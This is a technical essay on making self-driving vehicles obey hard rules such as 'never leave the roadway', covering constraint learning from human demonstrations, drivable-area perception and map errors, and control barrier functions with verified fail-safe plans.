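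According to Kim and colleagues, identifying a constraint exactly from demonstrations requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, and the constraint must be keeping each expert from a higher reward. Scobee and Sastry's grid has 81 squares and eight moves, so it would require 648 experts. On a real road, position and speed vary continuously, so no finite number would be enough. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems and aim instead for a policy that earns at least the expert's reward and breaks the true constraint no more than the expert does, up to a small error. This guarantee holds only on average over many runs, so it is weaker than an invariant.

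Another option is to treat all unseen behaviour as unsafe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this limits generalisation and can lead to very poor performance on new tasks. A vehicle built this way could not make a swerve that no recorded driver had needed. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) seek a compromise by weighing the estimated safety of each action against its reward. But the constraint is soft if enough reward can outweigh a danger.

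### One exception refutes a hard rule

A single recording can also make the maximum-likelihood formula reject a good rule. Suppose a million recorded drives stay on the roadway, and in one more a driver mounts the verge to let an ambulance past. Under the rule "never leave the roadway", that drive has probability 0, and because the drives' probabilities are multiplied together, so does the whole collection. Any constraint that permits the drive then has a higher likelihood, even an absurd one that forbids every verge except the twelve metres this driver used. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

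Human drivers may leave the roadway to let an ambulance pass. The rule "never leave the roadway" is still worth having, but it needs an exception or a higher-ranking rule about emergency vehicles.

A less strict model lets drivers break a rule with some small probability. If there were no rule and drivers used the verge in 1% of drives, about 10,000 of the million recordings would show it. Finding only one is strong evidence for a rule, even if drivers occasionally break it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) takes a step toward this by estimating how much risk the demonstrators tolerate when the outcome of an action is uncertain. However, a small allowance for violations does not distinguish a driver who made way for an ambulance from one who was looking at a phone. The model also works only if violations are rare.

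### Drivers who break the law

Drivers commonly violate stop signs. For *Reckless on our Roads*, NBC Connecticut recorded more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections. About 24% came to a full stop, nearly 71% rolled through slowly and 5.5% did not stop at all. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study*, which included 37 stop signs, found that nearly half of drivers treated them as yield signs. Bicycle Colorado is an advocacy group, its partner in the study works on automated traffic enforcement, and they picked places where residents had raised safety concerns, so the statewide rate may be lower.

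Tesla's figure for full stops is much lower than either. In August 2023, Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, according to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023). Much of the difference may come from what counts as stopping, since a car's speed log can show a slow creep that an observer would miss.

Elluswamy was speaking during a livestream in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tested version 12 of the company's driver-assistance software. The previous version had over 300,000 lines of hand-written driving code. Musk said that version 12 had almost none, and no line for stopping at stop signs. At one intersection the car slowed, rolled over the painted stop marker and drove on. Musk also said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Kothari does not explain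 how that training worked or whether it came before the drive.

Inverse constraint learning would not have found the rule "always stop at a stop sign" either, because NBC Connecticut's five hours of video show more than 1,700 drivers breaking it. Drivers stop fully more often when other traffic is crossing, so the constraint that best fits their behaviour is closer to "slow down, and give way if someone is coming". That may describe the drivers accurately, but the law requires a full stop every time.

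A developer could keep only the recordings with a full stop. At Elluswamy's rate, a million passes through stop signs would leave 5,000 usable examples, which may be enough to learn from, but selecting them requires knowing the rule. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on how its driver-assistance system fits a United Nations vehicle regulation, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and acquires traffic rules as an emergent property. It calls this approach incompatible with rules-based regulation. But someone has to decide which driving counts as high quality, and for stop signs that means applying the rule that cars must stop fully.

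### Experts who have never met the situation

Careful, law-abiding drivers can mislead the algorithm too. Bagnell observed that experts make mistakes in situations new to them. This is a problem for any method that imitates experts, and it causes an additional problem for inverse constraint learning, which assumes that drivers choose well and treats any better option they passed up as forbidden. Suppose a driver meets a wrong-way car on a motorway for the first time, brakes in the lane, and never thinks of the empty lane to the right. Moving into the empty lane would have been much better, so the algorithm infers that the lane was forbidden.

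Scobee and Sastry's full model allows for imperfect choices by multiplying the reward by a number β. The smaller β is, the more random the driver's choices are. But people drive consistently in everyday traffic and erratically in emergencies, so no single value of β suits both. Individual mistakes might cancel out over thousands of recordings, but rare scenarios aren't recorded that often. The guarantee from Kim and colleagues covers experts who choose imperfectly, but only ensures matching their safety, which is of little use when the expert has little experience with the situation.

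### Preference labels and counterexamples

People can judge a situation they have never driven through. Bagnell writes that Aurora's annotators label simulated scenes when expert demonstrations are unavailable or not informative enough. Some labels are preferences, where an annotator picks the better of two trajectories. The annotator has time to think, and the developer chooses the scene. To distinguish between the explanations for the 0.3-metre gap, a developer can set up scenes with the debris, the smooth footpath and the rough lane, and ask annotators about each.

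Preferences teach a system how much better one trajectory is than another. In a common model, the probability that an annotator prefers trajectory A to B is

1 / (1 + exp(*R*(B) − *R*(A))).

If annotators choose staying on the road over leaving it 99.9% of the time, the model assigns a reward difference of about 6.9. Any other reward of 7 would outweigh it, so the system has again learned a soft constraint. Engineers can use the labels to decide what the rule should be, but they still have to make it a hard constraint. Someone also has to think of the scenes to label. Bagnell does not report how many labels Aurora uses or how much they help.

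Another remedy is to show the learner counterexamples, which break the rule. Collecting real ones means driving dangerously, so Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate them by computer. Their method first learns from the demonstrations how the vehicle or robot moves, then looks for small changes to each demonstration that would have earned more reward. If the demonstrator was choosing well, something must have ruled those changes out, so the method labels them as forbidden and trains a neural network to recognise the boundary of what is allowed. In simulated robot tasks, the method produced safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, and it needed less data.

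Zhang and colleagues did not test their method on driving. It assumes that demonstrators obey the constraint and that no small change would improve their choices. The examples above each violate one of these assumptions. If a driver rolls past a stop sign at 5 miles per hour, the generated counterexample rolls past at 6, and the method learns a speed limit at the stop line. If drivers keep 0.3 metres from the kerb, the method treats a quicker path at 0.2 metres as forbidden, which supports the wrong rule. A human label would work better here, because marking one trajectory 0.1 metres from the kerb as acceptable rules out a 0.3-metre minimum.

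### Reading the rule from the traffic code

Inferring a rule from human driving is roundabout when the rule is already written down. Bagnell calls it "slow, expensive, and error-prone" to learn something that engineers can design into the system. A traffic code requires a full stop whether 24% of drivers comply or 0.5%, and the requirement doesn't change because one driver or ambulance rolls through. Urmson adds that most rules of the road are common across the United States, so a developer would not have to start again in every state.

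The code covers only part of driving, though. Urmson concedes that it does not specify how quickly a driver should slow down after another vehicle cuts in, and Aurora leaves such questions to learning. Legislators also wrote the code for people, who know what a roadway is and can tell when an exception applies, so an engineer has to supply that knowledge and judgment. Following the code exactly can also conflict with Aurora's goal of making its trucks predictable to other drivers. A driver used to seeing most vehicles roll through a stop sign may not expect the truck ahead to stop completely. That is more a reason to study how the truck stops, for instance how early it begins to brake, than to copy the rolling.

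Recordings are still useful when the rule comes from somewhere else. They can supply quantities that the code leaves open, such as how much room drivers normally leave beside a kerb. A developer can also use them to test a draft rule, for example by checking a million recorded drives against "never leave the roadway" and having someone look at every violation. Some violations will be bad driving, and others will be errors in the map. The drive with the ambulance, which was enough to refute the rule under maximum likelihood, would show the developer that the draft lacks an exception.

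## The internal predictions a rule depends on

A vehicle can obey a rule only if its software computes the things the rule mentions, whether engineers take the rule from the traffic code or infer it from recordings. Bagnell points out that engineers can write Aurora's example rule, "don't depart the roadway", only if the system has "a meaningful notion of 'roadway'". He doesn't define "roadway", which has at least four meanings that differ even on ordinary roads.

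### Four meanings of "roadway"

The legal meaning of "roadway" is narrower than most people would guess. The Texas Transportation Code's *Traffic Areas* defines it as the part of a highway "improved, designed, or ordinarily used for vehicular travel", excluding the berm and shoulder. Definitions titled *Roadway* from the Illinois General Assembly, the New Hampshire General Court and the West Virginia Legislature also exclude them.

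A truck that pulls onto a paved shoulder in Texas has left the legal roadway, though it may not have broken the law. The Texas Statutes' *Driving on Improved Shoulder* (2023) lets a driver use a paved right shoulder, when necessary and safe, for seven purposes, including stopping, avoiding a collision and following an official traffic sign. A rule that kept a self-driving truck on the legal roadway would forbid it to stop on the shoulder, which is often the best fallback on a highway. A developer who writes "never leave the roadway" probably means a wider area than the legal definition covers.

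The paved surface is wider. It is a physical thing that ends where the asphalt or concrete ends, and it includes a paved shoulder.

A third meaning comes from maps. Many developers store a high-definition map, which records lanes, edges and crossings far more precisely than a navigation map does. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) describes the map behind the dataset that Bahari and colleagues later used for their reshaped roads. It marks ground as drivable where driving is possible, "though not necessarily legal", which can include the shoulder. The map stores this area as one-metre squares, so its edge can be a large fraction of a metre from the real one.

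Finally, a network can mark, or segment, the drivable area in the current sensor data. In their survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn that finding road surface is not enough, because an obstacle, a traffic island or roadworks can make a surface that looks like road unusable. They also distinguish lane boundaries, which organise traffic within the road, from road boundaries, which are the road's physical limits.

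On a Texas highway with one lane in each direction and a paved shoulder, a crew might close the right-hand lane with cones while signs direct traffic onto the shoulder. Further on, there might be a turning lane that opened after the developer made its map.

| Place | Legal roadway | Paved surface | Mapped drivable area | Area segmented from sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane behind the cones | yes | yes | yes | no, if the network recognises the closure |
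| Paved shoulder with diverted traffic | no | yes | yes, in a map like Argoverse's | depends on the training labels |
| Gravel beyond the shoulder | no | no | no | usually no |
| New turning lane | yes | yes | no | yes |

The truck should take the shoulder and keep out of the closed lane. A rule based on the legal roadway would forbid the shoulder and allow the closed lane, and rules based on the pavement or the map would also let the truck drive through the cones. Only a rule based on the segmented area can be correct everywhere, and only if the network has learned about both cones and shoulders.

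### How a network produces a road edge

A network that segments the drivable area usually starts with an encoder, which turns camera images and lidar points into arrays of numbers called embeddings or features. Many current systems arrange these features in a grid seen from above, known as a bird's-eye view. Each cell might represent a patch of ground half a metre across and hold a few hundred numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning.

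Several smaller networks, called decoders, then read the same grid. One decoder outputs boxes for vehicles and pedestrians, with their positions and speeds. Another outputs lane lines and how the lanes connect, and a third gives the state of each traffic light. The drivable-area decoder outputs, for each cell, the probability *p* that a vehicle can drive there.

Decoders learn from labels, which are correct answers supplied by people or taken from a map. A common loss for one cell is −ln *p* if the label is "drivable" and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is not. With *p* = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the label agrees and 2.3 when it doesn't. Training adds up the losses over all the cells and combines them with those of the other outputs:

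*L* = *L*(trajectory) + *a* · *L*(drivable area) + *b* · *L*(objects) + *c* · *L*(traffic lights).

The developer chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Every decoder reads the same features, so reducing this total forces the encoder to keep information about the road edge even in scenes where the trajectory alone would not require it.

While the vehicle drives, the software can count every cell with *p* above some threshold, such as 0.5, as drivable. A rule can then test whether the vehicle's outline stays inside those cells. The threshold discards information because it treats a cell at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99. *UncAD* (2025) makes the related point that most end-to-end planners ignore the uncertainty in the maps they predict.

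Zhao and colleagues note that networks that output grids of labelled cells are easy to train, but the grids don't show how pieces of road connect. Some newer decoders output the road edge directly as a chain of points, which suits a planner better, but a gap in the chain could be a real side road or a stretch of kerb the network missed.

### The labels decide what the rule means

The training labels determine what an output represents, even if an engineer has named it "roadway". With labels like Argoverse's, it means ground where driving is possible, so a rule to stay inside it allows the truck to drive along the shoulder. According to Chang and colleagues, nuScenes, another public dataset, first came with a map that merged the drivable area and the sidewalks into one region. A decoder trained to reproduce that region would mark sidewalks as roadway, so a truck on the sidewalk would satisfy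 the rule.

Labels can also be in the wrong place. Drawing road edges by hand is expensive, so developers often copy them from a high-definition map into the vehicle's view. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) examines how errors in the vehicle's estimated position or heading shift the copied edges. Heading errors shift distant edges most. An error of one degree moves an edge 17 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres and 87 centimetres at 50 metres. The network tends to learn a blurred edge if the errors vary at random, but if they are all in the same direction, it learns an edge in the wrong place and may predict it with high confidence.

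### Explicit outputs and embeddings

A network can encode the information a rule needs without outputting it in a form the rule can use. *AutoE2E* (2026) contrasts its own design with UniAD, the end-to-end system that appeared in the NAVSIM and *Fail2Drive* results. UniAD produces tracked objects, a map, forecasts of other vehicles' motion and a grid of occupied space before planning a trajectory. *AutoE2E* plans directly from bird's-eye-view camera features and is also trained to reconstruct the route. Those features may well encode the road edge, since planning without it would be hard, but the network does not output the edge's position.

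An engineer could later train a decoder on the existing features. If the decoder recovered the edge accurately, that would show that the features contain the information, but not that the planner uses it. In *Fail2Drive*, for example, TransFuser++ made no use of its own detection on the blocked road.

Bagnell calls the choice between an explicit state and an embedding that captures the same thing "an important implementation detail". He cares more that the system's internal divisions are meaningful and fall in sensible places. He compares the system to a person who can report having thought the light was red but can't really explain why. That standard is reasonable for diagnosing a fault, but a hard constraint demands more, because the code that tests it needs a value for the road edge, which a decoder has to produce.

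A planner that receives only explicit outputs cannot react to anything the decoders leave out, such as a loose cable across the lane. If it also receives the embeddings, it might react to the cable, but its choices can then depend on information that no engineer can read.

### Three published designs

Aurora, Waymo and GM describe systems with readable intermediate outputs. Bagnell gives the example of a truck that fails to move off at a green light. Engineers can check whether the software detected the light, whether it got the colour right, and whether it wrongly expected another driver to run a red light. If all three were correct, the fault lies in the decision. With a network that has no such outputs, he argues, engineers could only collect more data, retrain and hope that fixes the problem.

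Waymo's 2025 account describes a "Sensor Fusion Encoder" that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects, their attributes and embeddings. The vision-language model that handles cases like the burning vehicle works alongside it. A "World Decoder" uses the output of both to produce forecasts of other road users, high-definition maps, trajectories and signals for checking those trajectories. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models but still rejects a single black box.

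*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), by GM's director of onboard autonomy, describes the company's design of the same name. Shared encoders produce embeddings, which decoders turn into readable maps and tracks of other road users. The trajectory generator receives both the embeddings and the decoded outputs, and guardrails then check each trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Training can also use the decoded outputs, for example by penalising trajectories that cross a boundary.

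| Developer | Readable outputs it names | Does the planner also use embeddings? | What applies the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | state of traffic lights, speeds and likely actions of other road users | not specified | the ranking of candidate trajectories |
| Waymo | objects, attributes, road graph, maps | yes | a separate validation layer |
| GM | tracks and maps | yes | guardrails on trajectories |

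The designs have much in common, but each company is describing its own product, and none reports testing its system without the readable outputs. Agarwal presents GM's design as a way to handle "99% of everyday autonomous driving" and leaves the rarest situations to other research. Bagnell wants written rules mainly for those rare situations.

Agarwal accepts that putting guardrails around an opaque end-to-end network improves safety, but he argues that inspection, validation and safety assurance remain difficult and that the network still needs a great deal of data.

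A guardrail can reject a trajectory that crosses the road edge, but it cannot show whether the network failed to detect the edge or detected it and planned a path across it anyway. The guardrail also needs to know where the edge is, so the developer still has to build a readable representation of it.

Agarwal's claim about validation is too broad for a single rule. If the guardrail could reliably detect the road edge on its own and had a fallback that always worked, it could keep the truck on the road whatever the network proposed, just as the condition on subtraction kept the counter from going negative. The developer would have to validate the guardrail and its perception, but not the network's reasoning. The claim is more convincing for the rest of driving, which no simple guardrail covers, such as judging whether a gap in traffic is big enough. Agarwal offers no measurements for either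 case.

### Sixteen textbook planners on one learned perception system

In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested whether hand-written code can drive using a network's readable outputs. He kept UniAD's trained perception frozen and replaced only its planner. The replacement planners had no stored map. They received UniAD's detected objects, its forecasts of their motion over six seconds and its drivable-area masks, along with the car's own motion and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

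The sixteen replacement planners each combined one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to turn it into a trajectory. A* searches a grid of half-metre squares for the best-scoring route and blocks every square outside the drivable-area mask. Hybrid A* searches only for paths that a car can physically steer. One trajectory method tries a fixed set of smooth curves, and another optimises the steering and acceleration over three seconds. Both penalise leaving the drivable area but do not forbid it, so staying inside is a soft constraint.

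Look ran the planners in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images from 3D reconstructions of real drives and adds cars to them. The 436 scenarios range from empty roads to roads where other cars steer straight at the test vehicle. The score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average mark for avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area, keeping a safe time gap and driving comfortably.

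UniAD's planner scored 32.0. The best textbook planner, hybrid A* with optimisation, scored 41.8, a gain of 9.7 points when calculated from the unrounded scores, with a standard error of 1.4. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's and seven scored lower, but only six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors.

The benefit was greatest with stationary cars. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 39% of the 80 scenarios that had one, and the best textbook planner hit it in 16%. The textbook planner pulled away more slowly, reaching 2.2 metres per second after one second instead of 3.5, which might be part of the reason. It can't be the whole reason, because the gain was largest, at 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds, and smallest, at 4.0, where the textbook planner was much slower.

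UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception system, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment does not show how much planning and perception each contributed. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner hit no car but did not finish the route.

The result shows that UniAD's readable outputs contained enough information to avoid some crashes that its learned planner did not. It also shows a practical use for such outputs, since the swap would be impossible without them. It does not show that readable outputs make a system drive better, because Look had no version of UniAD without them to compare, and WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. A developer would also have had to know which textbook planner to pick. The one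 with the lowest error against human trajectories on recorded nuScenes scenes scored 34.9 in HUGSIM, only slightly better than UniAD's own planner.

Look also did not test a rule like "never leave the roadway". Staying in the drivable area was only one part of the score, and driving in the oncoming lane carried no penalty. The drivable-area masks often omitted the branch that the route took, so the textbook planner left the route during turns more often than UniAD's planner did.

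### Missed edges and false edges

Look's turns are an example of a false edge, where the system reports that the road ends although it continues. If "stay inside the drivable area" is a hard constraint, the planner cannot take the turn and must choose another road or use its fallback, which may mean stopping in traffic. When the system misses a real edge, it counts part of the verge as road, and the rule lets the truck drive there.

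Zhao and colleagues list common causes of missed road edges. Wear and snow hide lane markings, and parked vehicles block the view of the kerb. Lidar can measure the height of a kerb, but its points become sparse at long range, and a gravel verge level with the asphalt has no step to measure. In such places a developer can reduce missed edges by requiring a higher probability before counting a cell as road, but this creates more false edges.

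### Outdated maps

A stored map avoids many of these problems because it shows the edge under snow and around a blind bend, but it fails when the road changes. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) used a self-driving fleet in six American cities to measure how often this happens. They divided city streets into squares 30 metres across and counted permanent changes to lanes or pedestrian crossings over five months. About 7 in 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto.

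Such changes are rare at any one spot, but a car meets them often enough to matter over a long drive. Lambert and Hays put the chance of meeting a changed square at about 5.5 in 100,000. If each square takes 30 metres to cross, that is roughly one every 340 miles of city driving. Many of these changes would leave the road edge where it was, but the count excludes highways and temporary roadworks, and temporary changes are far more frequent in cities than permanent ones. Lambert and Hays would leave temporary changes to the vehicle's own perception. They warn that a system that treats its map as certain could make confident but wrong assumptions.

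Detecting that the map is wrong is difficult. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem. Building the map from sensors during the drive avoids outdated data, but *D2HDMap* (2026) notes that this works poorly at long range and where something blocks the view.

A developer with both a map and sensors must decide what the system does when they conflict. If the system on the Texas highway treats a place as drivable only when both sources mark it, it stays out of the closed lane but also out of the new turning lane. If either source is enough, it can use the new lane but may also drive through the cones. Requiring both gives better protection against leaving the road but causes more unnecessary stops. Waymo uses its map as an input alongside the sensors, so the system can override an old map. The edge of the drivable area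 is then a learned prediction again and can be wrong.

### Hazards without a category

A decoder can output only the categories it has labels for. If it sorts ground into road, kerb and verge, it divides all its probability among those three. It must therefore classify floodwater over a lane as one of them, and "road" may well be the closest match. Adding labels helps, but only for conditions that someone has anticipated. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) proposes labels that distinguish areas closed off by cones from areas that are physically impassable, such as floodwater. It also notes that stored maps often omit lane diversions at roadworks.

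Two recalls in 2026 involved vehicles that stayed on the road but drove where they should not have. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June after more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona in which its vehicles failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones. The rule "never leave the roadway" would not have prevented these incidents, because a closed freeway lane is still roadway.

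The other recall followed an incident in April, when an unoccupied Waymo vehicle drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, the vehicles could slow down after detecting standing water on faster roads but fail to stop. The system apparently had a prediction about the water but responded to it wrongly, so more labels might not have helped.

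### When the rule and the policy share an error

A rule that uses the same prediction as the policy cannot correct an error in that prediction. Suppose the drivable-area output misplaces the road edge at 1 bend in 10,000, and the policy follows it off the road each time. Suppose the policy also cuts across a correctly placed edge at another 10 bends in 10,000. A hard rule against crossing the predicted edge would prevent those 10 departures but not the one caused by the misplaced edge.

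Departures fall from 11 in 10,000 bends to 1. In the remaining departure, the truck is on the verge but the software's records show it inside the drivable area, so an engineer who searched those records for violations would find none.

In Look's experiment, predictions of other cars failed in a similar way. When a car steered at the test vehicle, UniAD did not predict the turn. The textbook planners checked their trajectories against UniAD's forecasts, so they accepted trajectories that ended in a crash. The best textbook planner scored 12.9 in these scenarios, against 13.9 for UniAD's own planner.

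The remedy is to give the rule its own detector, such as one that finds kerbs using only lidar when the policy relies mainly on cameras. If the policy misses the edge at 1 bend in 10,000, and the detector misses 1 edge in 100 independently of the policy, both will be wrong at only 1 bend in a million. In practice, their errors are likely to be related. Deep snow, for example, can cover both the markings that a camera needs and the kerb that lidar would measure. If the detector misses half of the edges that the policy misses, both will be wrong at 1 bend in 20,000, which is only twice as good as having no second detector. The two may also share errors because a developer trained both on labels from the same faulty map.

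## Turning "never leave the roadway" into a checkable condition

Given an estimate of where the road ends, an engineer can write "never leave the roadway" as a condition that code tests on every trajectory. The simplest version tests whether the vehicle is on the road. A stronger version also accounts for the vehicle's momentum, but it relies on assumptions about tyre grip, perception and other drivers.

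### The whole vehicle at every moment

Write *x*(*t*) for the vehicle's state at time *t*, which includes its position, heading and speed. Write *F*(*x*) for its footprint, the patch of ground its body covers, and *D* for the drivable area. A trajectory that lasts *T* seconds passes the test if

*F*(*x*(*t*)) ⊆ *D* for every *t* from 0 to *T*,

which means that no part of the footprint ever lies outside the drivable area.

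The footprint matters because planning software often tracks a single point, such as the vehicle's centre. A car 4.8 metres long and 1.9 metres wide extends 0.95 metres to either side of its centre when it points straight along the road. If it turns by 4°, one front corner extends 1.12 metres to the side. A truck's footprint also has to include the trailer, which cuts inside the tractor's path on tight bends.

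This test gives only a yes or a no, and a planner also needs a measure of how close the vehicle is to leaving the road. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) use a signed distance to each road edge, which is positive while the vehicle is inside. They store each edge as a chain of straight segments and cover the vehicle with equal circles, since the distance from a circle to an edge is quick to compute. For a vehicle of length ℓ and width *w*, each of *n* circles needs a radius of √((ℓ/2*n*)² + (*w*/2)²). With three circles, the test treats the car above as 29 centimetres wider on each side. Five circles reduce this to 11 centimetres but take longer to check.

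Software usually tests a trajectory at intervals. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so a corner of the car could cross the road edge and return between two tests. Computing the whole region that the car might cover during each interval prevents such a crossing from being missed. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) applies this kind of check to a simulated traffic scene. It treats the road boundary as a forbidden region and allows for disturbances and measurement errors when computing where the car could be.

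### On the road but unable to stay there

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, or 56 miles per hour, with its nearest corner 0.8 metres from the edge. A steering correction takes 0.3 seconds to have any effect and then changes the car's sideways speed by 2 metres per second every second. If the car moves outward at sideways speed *v*, it travels

0.3*v* + *v*²/(2 × 2)

metres towards the edge before the correction stops the drift. (This ignores the small movement of the corner as the car turns back.)

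If the car is heading 2° outward, *v* is 0.87 metres per second. The car drifts 0.26 metres during the delay and another 0.19 while correcting, so it needs 0.45 metres and stays on the road. At 4°, *v* is 1.74 metres per second and the car needs 1.28 metres. It crosses the edge after about half a second and ends up 0.48 metres past it. The car can stay on the road only if its outward angle is no more than just under 3°.

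Both cars start on the road, in the same place and at the same speed. Checking the next few seconds of each trajectory would reveal the difference, but too late, because every trajectory available to the 4° car leaves the road. The system should have rejected the earlier trajectory that brought the car to that state. The invariant must therefore include only states from which the car can still stay on the road.

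### Forward invariance and barrier functions

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define safety this way and describe how to find such a set when control is limited. The engineer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as a swerve or hard braking, and scores each state by the worst value that the manoeuvre would produce. Here the manoeuvre is the steering correction, and the score is the distance left at its closest point to the edge:

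*h* = *d* − *rv* − *v*²/4.

In this formula, *d* is the current distance to the edge, *v* is the outward speed (zero if the car is moving inward), and *r* is the time until a correction takes effect, which is 0.3 seconds if the software has not yet ordered one. The safe set consists of all states with *h* ≥ 0. The 2° car is inside it, with *h* = 0.35 metres, while the 4° car is outside, with *h* = −0.48 metres.

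Once the correction begins, *h* stays constant because *d* and *rv* shrink at the same rate during the delay, and *d* and *v*²/4 shrink at the same rate after it. A car that starts correcting while *h* is positive therefore never reaches the edge. This plays the same role in the proof as the condition on subtraction did for the counter.

A result by Nagumo from the 1940s gives the general rule. For a smooth *h*, the set *h* ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when *h* never decreases at the boundary, where *h* = 0. A controller that used only this rule could do nothing until the last moment and then have to react abruptly. A control barrier function extends the requirement to the whole set. At every state, the vehicle must have some command available for which

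d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(*h*) = *kh*. Then *h* may fall quickly while it is large but must fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

If the 2° car keeps going straight, its *h* falls at 0.87 metres per second. With *k* = 1 per second, the condition allows *h* to fall at only 0.35 metres per second, so the car has to start correcting at once. With *k* = 5, it can go straight for another 0.2 seconds. Both values keep the car on the road, and the engineer chooses between an early, gentle response and a late one that interferes less with the planner. Software that issues commands ten times a second also needs a safety margin, since *h* can fall by nine centimetres between commands.

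The condition also handles small disturbances. If noise pushes the vehicle slightly outside the safe set, *h* becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise. This works only if the vehicle has a command that makes *h* rise. For the 4° car, even the strongest correction only holds *h* at −0.48.

Xu and colleagues tested a barrier condition for road edges on simulated model cars 16 centimetres long. They undertrained a policy so that it drove badly, and on four road layouts it hit the road boundary an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times per 30-second run. When software adjusted the policy's commands to satisfy the condition, the policy had no collisions in any run. However, the software had the exact position of the road edges, and there was no other traffic. The model cars could also brake or accelerate at 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration due to gravity, so they had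 far more control than the car in the example above. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that where a road narrows abruptly there may be no command that satisfies the condition, especially if control is tightly limited.

### Plans that end in a verified stop

The formula for *h* was easy to find because the example involved only one edge and one direction of movement. Ames and colleagues warn that computing *h* numerically becomes hard as the number of quantities in the state grows. An alternative is to find one manoeuvre that shows the vehicle is still in the safe set, without describing the whole set.

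*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes software that checks the vehicle's planned motion in every planning cycle. The software takes the first part of the planner's intended trajectory and appends a fail-safe trajectory, which brings the vehicle to a safe state such as a standstill. It then checks the combined trajectory against every position that other road users could occupy. To apply the roadway rule, a developer would also check that the vehicle's footprint stays inside the drivable area until the end of the combined trajectory.

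Suppose a truck has a verified plan A, which is to keep driving for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop in its lane. While the truck drives the first part, the software tries to verify plan B, which starts where that part ends. If B passes, the truck drives the first part of B and keeps B's stop in reserve. If B fails, or the computer does not finish in time, the truck brakes to a stop as planned in A. Either way, it has a verified plan for the next cycle, so a truck that starts with a verified plan always has one.

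As with the counter, the argument does not depend on how the planner chooses. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested this in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). They connected the safety layer to a planner that did not account for other traffic and ran it in critical urban scenes recorded on real roads. The vehicle still executed only safe trajectories.

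The developer has to decide how hard the vehicle should brake in a fail-safe stop. From 25 metres per second, braking at 4 m/s² takes 6.25 seconds and 78 metres, and braking at 8 m/s² takes half the time and distance. A gentler stop is more comfortable but needs a longer stretch of clear road, so the software fails to verify it more often and the vehicle has to stop more often. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

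A plan can end with the vehicle still moving if it is in a region where it can remain safe indefinitely. Pek and Althoff compute such regions in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. A fail-safe plan may also leave its lane. In a simulated highway scene from Pek, Koschi and Althoff, the fail-safe trajectory moves onto the shoulder to avoid a car that might cut in. That trajectory passes the roadway rule only if the drivable area includes the shoulder.

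### A margin for error

The conditions so far use exact values for the vehicle's position and the road edge. In practice both are estimates, so a developer shrinks the drivable area by a margin *m* on each side, which reduces the usable width by 2*m*.

Suppose roadworks squeeze traffic into a single lane 3.6 metres wide with a barrier on each side. A truck 2.6 metres wide has half a metre to spare on each side, and a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.85 metres. Suppose also that the position error and the edge error each have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If they are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 14 centimetres. For errors that follow a bell curve, the choice of margin works out as follows:

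| Margin on each side | Chance that the error at one edge exceeds it | Room left for the truck, each side | Room left for the car, each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 m | 1 in 44 | 0.22 m | 0.57 m |
| 0.42 m | 1 in 740 | 0.08 m | 0.43 m |
| 0.57 m | 1 in 32,000 | none | 0.28 m |

With the largest margin, the truck cannot enter the lane, although it would physically fit. With the middle margin, it has to hold its position to within eight centimetres. The figures also assume that errors vary at random, but errors from a faulty map do not.

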